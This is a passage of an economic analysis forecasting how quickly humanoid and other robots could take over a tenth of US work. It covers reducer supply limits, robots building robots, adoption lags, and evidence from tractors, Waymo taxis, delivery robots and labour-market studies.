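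The parts in shortest supply are precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. The table shows how many humanoids a year the world's current output of each part could supply if humanoids used all of it.

| Part | Humanoids a year |
| --- | --- |
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
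| Strain wave reducers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

These limits are for a simple robot without very dexterous hands. Tesla's design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers followed, each robot might need three times as many reducers. But reducers are easier to make than computer chips, and Chinese suppliers are expanding quickly. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and think a rise of 10 to 30 times is plausible if demand jumped suddenly.

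If such a shock came at the end of 2027, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. Todd's forecast of a billion a year would need 2,000 times today's output of planetary reducers, so his five-year timeline looks far too short unless designers can do without them.

### How many robots a tenth of work would need

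The US government's pay survey covers about 153 million employees. If each works 2,000 hours a year, a tenth of their work is about 30.6 billion hours, or the work of 15.3 million full-time people. The number of robots needed to do this work depends on how many hours each robot works and how much it gets done in an hour.

| Robot's output per hour compared with a person's | One shift (2,000 hours a year) | Two shifts (4,000) | Three shifts (6,000) |
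| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 15 million | 7.7 million | 5.1 million |
| 76%, as for the packing robot | 20 million | 10 million | 6.7 million |
| 40% | 38 million | 19 million | 13 million |

The true number of hours is probably somewhat lower because many employees work part-time, though the survey also leaves out the self-employed. Ten million robots, the middle figure in the table, is a reasonable central estimate. If robots last eight years, keeping ten million in service takes 1.25 million new ones a year. That is 32 times the number of industrial robots American factories installed in 2025, which was almost 38,500.

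Epoch's plausible range of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year is for the whole world. If the United States took a quarter of them, it would have ten million within four to eight years of world production reaching that range. If it took only 6 per cent, its share of industrial robots in 2025, the number in service would level off at between 2.6 and 5 million, well short of the number needed to do a tenth of work, unless world production kept growing.

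If costs fall slowly and the 10 per cent mark is decades away, factories would have plenty of time to expand, so production capacity matters mainly if AI makes robots useful suddenly. Even then, carmakers already build far more vehicles each year than a fleet of driverless taxis and trucks would need, so the shortage of reducers would mainly delay work that needs robot arms.

### Robots that build robots

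Some writers expect much faster growth than any of these figures, because robots could make more robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as that done by people. They expect a century of technological progress in under ten years once AI does as much research as people do, and think this would probably bring explosive industrial expansion too.

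An ordinary factory needs workers, and a country can't double its workforce in a year. If robots can do the work, each new one adds to the labour available for making more robots, mining ore and building power stations. RethinkX expects robots to cost far less than $10,000 once robots build all of them, because the labour cost at every earlier stage of production would disappear.

A rough calculation shows why people take seriously the idea of robots building robots. Agility Robotics plans to employ 500 people at a factory with a target of 10,000 robots a year, or about 100 hours of factory labour per robot. A robot that worked 6,000 hours a year at a person's pace could assemble 60 others. But assembly is only the last step. If a humanoid sells for $23,000 and labour costs an assumed $5 an hour along the supply chain, making the robot, including its parts and materials, can take at most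 4,600 hours of paid labour. A fleet that only built more robots could then more than double in a year, provided that labour was the only thing in short supply.

Adding a second shift of robots doesn't shorten the time it takes to harden a gear or get a permit. Owners of land, ore and electricity will also charge more as demand rises, so a robot would still cost something even if making it took no human labour. American synthetic rubber, the fastest-growing of Epoch's wartime cases, expanded 4.65-fold a year, but the industry still took four years to build, even with government money.

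Opinions about the robots themselves differ even more. Alex Gajewski, who co-founded the robotics lab Pantograph, told Hindustan Times that a robot will be able to assemble others of its kind in less than two years. The same article notes that doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years, especially in a dusty factory. Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* cites the difficulty of matching the human hand, which has about 17,000 touch sensors. Some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a robot fingertip, but none has made them durable enough for heavy use. According to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026), the obstacles, including jobs that last hours rather than minutes, are likely to take many years and perhaps decades to overcome.

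A supporter could answer that robots don't need human hands to build robots, because factories are controlled settings that suit machines and engineers could design a robot that is easy for other robots to assemble. But robotic arms already help to make other robots, and the yearly output of arms still takes about eight years to double, so any explosion in output would have to come from automating the work that people still do.

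Denain and Rivière leave the feedback from robots building robots out of their estimates up to 2030, because it would begin only after many capable robots were already at work. They also assume that human engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. If they are right about when the feedback would begin, it would do little to bring forward the first few million robots but could greatly shorten the time to the tens of millions after that.

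## From cheaper robots to robots at work

Robots will do a tenth of work some years after they become cheaper than people for that work. Employers are slow to replace equipment and rebuild workplaces, especially when the savings are small, as they are when robots first become cheaper.

### Why employers wait

Many employers already own machines that do part of the job. Suppose a warehouse has the packing robot from the earlier example, which costs $35,000 a year, including $15,000 for running it. A newer robot would do the same work for $25,000 a year. The warehouse has already paid for the old robot, so keeping it costs only the $15,000 a year for running it, and the warehouse keeps it until it wears out. If such machines last eight years, about one in eight comes up for replacement each year. This delays new robots less when they replace people, because an employer can stop paying wages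 but can't recover the price of a machine.

Adapting buildings causes longer delays, because robots can do half of all physical work only in workplaces built for them, and rebuilding is cheapest when a site needs a refit anyway. If restaurants refit their kitchens every 15 years, a robot that needs a different kitchen could take 15 years to reach them all, even if every owner wanted one right away.

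People who can install robots are also scarce. According to *How exposed is work to robotics?*, deployment cost, integration time and the skill needed to program and maintain a system remain major barriers. A tenth of American work would need about ten million robots. If each took 800 hours of design and programming ($80,000 at an assumed $100 an hour), installing them all over ten years would take 400,000 engineers. If companies installed them in batches of ten identical stations, it would take 40,000.

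Unclear rules and unclear legal responsibility add to the delay. *Forrester predicts cautious surge in humanoid robots* (Mitchell, 2026) summarises research by the advisory firm Forrester, which found that rules on the safety, cybersecurity and accountability of humanoids remain underdeveloped. These gaps make extra work for companies' risk teams and can slow approval where robots would meet the public. If a robot in a shop knocks a customer over, the shop, the robot's maker, the software supplier and the installer could dispute who pays.

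Customers may prefer a person to a robot, as the family of someone in a care home might. But some prefer the machine, such as taxi passengers who pay extra for a driverless car.

Finally, a buyer may do better by waiting for a cheaper model. Buying now instead of next year makes sense if the robot saves more in that year than it costs to own. This cost is the interest on the robot's price plus its loss of value from wear and from the falling price of new robots. The table shows the cost for the $160,000 packing installation, assuming 8 per cent interest and an eight-year life.

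| Yearly fall in the price of a new installation | Cost of owning one for the first year |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | $32,800 |
| 3% | $37,000 |
| 10% | $46,800 |
| 15% | $53,800 |

On one shift, the robot saves $22,240 a year in labour after running costs, so the warehouse should wait at any of these rates. On two shifts, it saves $47,480, and the warehouse should buy now if prices fall by 3 per cent a year. At 10 per cent, it has little reason to prefer either choice. At 15 per cent, it should wait a year, by which time the installation would cost $136,000 and be worth buying.

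### Adding the lag to the date

The spread of a new machine often follows an S-shaped path, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the last users switch. Forecasters usually describe it with a *logistic curve*:

share of users at time t = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here m is the year when half of the eventual users have switched, and k sets how fast they switch. The ratio of users to non-users grows by a factor of e^k each year. At 10 per cent adoption that ratio is 1 to 9, and at 90 per cent it is 9 to 1, so it has to grow 81-fold. That takes ln(81) ÷ k, or about 4.4 ÷ k years, which is about 20 years when k is 0.22.

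Suppose that robots do 10 per cent of a task when they match people's average cost, and that this share rises to 90 per cent over the next 20 years. Some employers switch early because they pay high wages or run three shifts. Half of the task has switched to robots ten years after the costs are equal. Applying this lag to every task on the bell curve of cost ratios gives the year when robots would do a given share of all work. If robot prices fall by 3 per cent a year, robots would be cheaper than people for 10 per cent of work in year 40, but would do only about 6 per cent of all work. They would reach 10 per cent in year 49.

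The delay is nine years rather than ten because a few employers adopt early, and the tasks about to become cheaper for robots to do outnumber those that just became cheaper. The table gives the result for other speeds.

| Yearly fall in robot costs | Cost-competitive for 10% of work | In use, if adoption takes 10 years to go from 10% to 90% | 20 years | 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | Year 40 | Year 45 | Year 49 | Year 53 |
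| 5% | Year 24 | Year 28 | Year 32 | Year 36 |
| 10% | Year 12 | Year 16 | Year 19 | Year 22 |
| 15% | Year 7 to 8 | Year 12 | Year 15 | Year 18 |

The adoption lag hardly changes a forecast that already runs to the 2060s. But if AI makes costs fall by 15 per cent a year, a 20-year adoption period doubles the wait, so anyone who expects a trend break has to consider adoption as carefully as prices.

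### Tractors and horses

The replacement of horses and mules by tractors on American farms is well measured. According to the farm census, 3.6 per cent of farms had a tractor in 1920, about 13.5 per cent in 1930, 23 per cent in 1940 and 47 per cent in 1950. A logistic curve through the 1920 and 1950 figures has a growth rate, k, of about 0.105 a year, so going from 10 to 90 per cent would take about 42 years. The number of horses and mules on farms fell from more than 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960.

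Economists often took the slow spread of tractors as proof that farmers were slow to change. Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, tested the idea with a model in which farmers always choose the more profitable method and face no delays. The model roughly reproduced the actual pace of adoption. Early tractors were much worse than later ones, and although horses needed a lot of labour, labour stayed cheap until farm wages rose in the 1940s.

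If they are right, much of the lag in the history of technology reflects a cost difference that took decades to close. The 40-year forecast already allows for that difference, so adding the tractor's 42 years would count the same delay twice. An extra lag of five to fifteen years is easier to defend. The tractor was also simpler to adopt than many robots, because a farmer could use it on the same field the horses had ploughed.

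### What workplaces have installed

Chinese factories installed 354,000 of the world's 603,000 new industrial robots in 2025, or 59 per cent, according to DC News' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja*, a Romanian report on figures from the International Federation of Robotics. Installations in the European Union fell 11 per cent to 60,500, and Germany's fell 8 per cent as its car industry shrank.

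The number of robots in use rose by only about 420,000, so roughly 180,000 of the new machines, or three in ten, made up for old ones that left the count. The federation assumes that a robot lasts 12 years, and factories installed close to 180,000 in 2013.

The number of robots per worker is a measure of adoption. The federation counted 74 robots for every 10,000 factory workers worldwide in 2016 and 162 in 2023, a rise of about 12 per cent a year. South Korea had the highest ratio in 2023, at 1,012, more than three times that of the United States. Adoption also varies between industries in the same country. Türkiye has 52 robots per 10,000 workers in manufacturing as a whole and 374 in its car industry, according to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*. According to the same report, 59 per cent of new robots worldwide are used for handling parts and feeding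 machines, and 16 per cent for welding and soldering.

South Korea may already be at the top of the S-curve. It has installed around 31,000 robots a year since 2019, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Peste 5 mil. de roboți industriali activi în fabrici, la nivel global*. But car makers' investment cycles could also explain the plateau, and the federation thinks new car plants could lift Korean demand from 2027. It sees no sign that long-term growth is ending worldwide, partly because easier programming and integration are making robots affordable for new kinds of customers.

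Few firms use robots. *Automation and the Workforce* (2022), by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, analysed an American census survey and found that about 2 per cent of firms used them in the late 2010s. Most of these firms were large, and together they employed roughly 15 per cent of workers. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 7 per cent of EU businesses with at least ten employees used robots in 2018, including 25 per cent of large businesses and 5 per cent of small ones. A firm counts as a user if it has a single robot, so these figures overstate how much of the work robots do. They are also eight years old, and cheaper robot arms may have brought in more small firms since.

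### Self-driving taxis

Taxi driving is a better test of the forecast than factory work, because taxi drivers top Anthropic's list of exposed occupations and the technology already works on public roads. Waymo, the American leader, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. It has reported its number of paid weekly rides since then.

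| Date | Paid rides a week | Time for rides to double |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 3 months |
| February 2025 | 200,000 | 6 months |
| February 2026 | 400,000 | 12 months |

Each doubling of Waymo's weekly rides took twice as long as the one before. Growth of 100 per cent a year is still fast, but a forecaster who had extrapolated from growth in the summer of 2024 would have expected over six million rides a week by February 2026. Waymo provided 400,000, about 2.5 per cent of the weekly average at Lyft, the smaller of the two big American ride-hailing companies, which provided 828 million rides in 2024.

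The fleet was also small. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles over their behaviour near school buses. At about 400,000 rides a week, each car made around 19 trips a day.

Waymo doesn't publish its cost per ride, so this rough calculation uses the invented driverless taxi from earlier, with $90,000 of sensors and computers on top of an ordinary car. If the taxi lasts five years at 19 trips a day, the extra equipment costs about $2.60 a trip. A driver who earns $22.88 an hour, the average for highly exposed workers, and completes two trips an hour costs about $11.40 a trip. The driverless taxi is therefore cheaper only if remote staff, depots, cleaning, software and any extra insurance cost less than $8.80 a trip. A company with a few hundred cars in a city could easily spend more than that a trip, while one with ten thousand could spend far less.

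Fares don't show what rides cost to provide, because a company can sell them at a loss. But many passengers were willing to pay more for a car without a driver, although some may have paid for the novelty. Obi, a company that compares ride prices, found that in San Francisco in spring 2025 an average Waymo trip cost $20.43, against $15.58 with Uber and $14.44 with Lyft. Around the end of that year, the averages were $19.69, $17.47 and $15.47.

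Permits differ from place to place, so a driverless taxi service that works well in one state may have to start again in the next. In California, a company needs one permit to run cars without a driver and another to charge for rides. In New York, Waymo's first permit, from August 2025, allowed it to test a few cars with a trained person behind the wheel. One serious accident can also end a company's business. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' taxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding the service 14 months later.

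### Robots on the pavement

Delivery robots on pavements have spread slowly even though they are much simpler machines. Epoch AI lists food delivery among the jobs that autonomous robots already do commercially in several cities. Starship, founded in 2014, makes a wheeled robot that delivers meals at four miles an hour, and it had about 2,700 of them by late 2025.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee saw Starship's robots at work on a university campus about six years ago and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate in the magazine *Asterisk* between Lee and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, about when AI systems could keep themselves running without people. In it, Lee says that Starship is now far bigger but its robots are still not everywhere. He doesn't know exactly why, but suspects a mixture of engineering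 work to make them more reliable and easier to repair, the human labour needed to maintain them, and thin margins.

The margins are thin partly because the robot is slow. A delivery one mile away takes half an hour there and back, so a robot can make at most two an hour. If each brings in $3 (an assumed figure) and the robot works ten hours a day, it earns $60 a day. Half an hour of human help to free a robot stuck at a kerb or fix a broken wheel would cost about $12, a fifth of the day's income. Better software would reduce this cost, but it wouldn't raise the price customers will pay by much.

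### How long after a working prototype

Lee concludes from sidewalk robots and Waymo that physical products take longer than people expect, because companies have to build factories, raise capital, win approval and make machines that last. A humanoid that needs a new elbow motor every week is useless to an employer, however skilful it is. For most tasks, a simpler machine can already do 90 per cent of the work if a person sets a box of parts beside it, so people and robots may go on working together for a long time. Other tasks, such as repairs at a remote mine, need somebody on the spot for the 1 per cent that the robot can't do. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion affordable, durable robots.

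Cotra thinks control software holds robots back more than their bodies do. Developers used to automate physical tasks one at a time, as they once did with arithmetic and chess. But language models learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time because they were trained on a very broad range of material, and she expects general-purpose robots to follow that pattern. If she is right, many tasks would begin their S-curves together.

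Another reply to Lee is that general-purpose robots need fewer changes to the site. As the Stanford Emerging Technology Review points out, the physical world is designed around the human body, so a robot of similar shape should fit into it better than other machines. Such a robot could start in an ordinary kitchen without waiting for the next refit, and would need less of an installer's time. This would remove two large causes of delay, but not the others. Waymo's cars and Starship's robots use existing roads and pavements, so nobody had to rebuild a workplace for them, yet both spread slowly. However, both depend on public streets and the goodwill of city governments. A robot in a private warehouse needs much less permission, so it could spread faster.

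Even Lee's pace would be fast enough to matter for this forecast. If the number of good robots in the world grew at a steady rate from 10,000 to 100 million over 15 years, it would pass 40 million after 13 or 14 years. The United States would then have ten million if it took a quarter of them. The larger disagreement is about when the working prototype will arrive. Lee doubts that humanoids are anywhere close, while Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to sustain itself within ten years, which would require robots far beyond anything on sale.

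### What managers plan

Managers expect much faster adoption than the record suggests. Intel, a chipmaker that would profit from more robots, surveyed 800 senior leaders at organisations with a turnover above $500 million. TechRadar's *Robot co-workers could soon be a common sight* reports that 60 per cent expect to run fleets of robots within five years, but only 40 per cent have a strategy for combining robots and staff. On average, the leaders think that within three years a robot will be more cost-effective than hiring a person in their sector. By Anthropic's figures, that point is decades away for most physical work.

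Forrester, which sells research and advice to companies considering such purchases, found that 69 per cent of the people who make decisions about automation are adopting humanoids or planning to. Mitchell reports that Forrester also expects targeted trials rather than site-wide use over the next two years. Forrester mentions companies that used humanoids to cut labour costs by 20 per cent in repetitive work, but these are the firms with the best results.

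However, the International Federation of Robotics counted only about 7,000 humanoids sold worldwide in 2025 for industrial and professional use, according to DC News. Many of the buyers wanted them to produce training data, and car makers that are testing humanoids typically have fewer than ten. If every buyer had taken ten, there would have been only 700 buyers. Most of the 69 per cent "adopting or planning to adopt" humanoids must therefore have still been planning.

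Forecasters who don't sell robots are more cautious about the next few years. In Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers*, 35 people forecast how employment in these jobs will differ from its 2025 level. The factors they consider most important include four-legged and humanoid robots not being ready for mass deployment, which points to more jobs in 2030, and the prospect of firms leasing robots cheaply, which points to fewer in 2035. They also list unions as a factor slowing automation. The group is small, but its reasoning fits a lag of several years between a usable robot and its effect on jobs.

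### What earlier robots did to jobs and pay

Anthropic found that jobs more exposed to robots lost more in wages and employment over the past 50 years. Because this finding comes from comparing occupations, it shows a correlation but does not establish that robots caused the decline. For example, taxi driving ranks at the top for exposure, but robots drove almost no taxis before 2020, so any earlier change in drivers' pay had another cause.

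Exposed workers are also more often men, less educated and lower paid than other workers. Liu et al. (2025) measured technological change in general over almost two centuries and found that throughout the twentieth century it raised demand for occupations whose workers were better educated, better paid and more often women. Computers and office machines could therefore have produced much of the pattern that Anthropic found. Liu et al.'s model predicts that AI will reverse this trend and raise demand for lower-paid, male-dominated work, though robots could then reduce that demand.

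Studies of robots that employers have installed come closer to measuring cause and effect, but Anthropic (2026) notes in a March labour-market report that they reach opposing conclusions. Two of the best-known studies disagree with each other.

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared local labour markets in the United States from 1990 to 2007. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries in 1990 and the later spread of robots in each industry. To avoid mistaking the effects of local booms and slumps for those of robots, they used the spread of robots in European countries as a guide to what technology had made possible. They found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. If there are about 1,650 adults for every thousand workers, a fall of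 0.2 points means about 3.3 jobs lost per robot.

*Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. It found that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour worked and lowered the prices of what the industries made. Robots did not significantly reduce total employment, although the share of work done by low-skilled people fell.

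The results conflict less than they seem to. A car plant that installs robots may cut jobs in its own town while cheaper cars leave buyers with more money to spend elsewhere. A comparison of towns shows the local job losses more clearly than the effect of that extra spending. The industry comparison covers more countries but can miss workers who left the industry and did not find an equally good job.

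Neither study goes past 2007, and the robots they covered were mostly fixed-program factory arms. An arm that displaces 3.3 workers has more than four times the effect of the hypothetical packing robot, which does 0.76 of a person's work on one shift. The estimate for 1990 to 2007 would probably be too high for robots that are slower, work beside people and save their owners only a few per cent.
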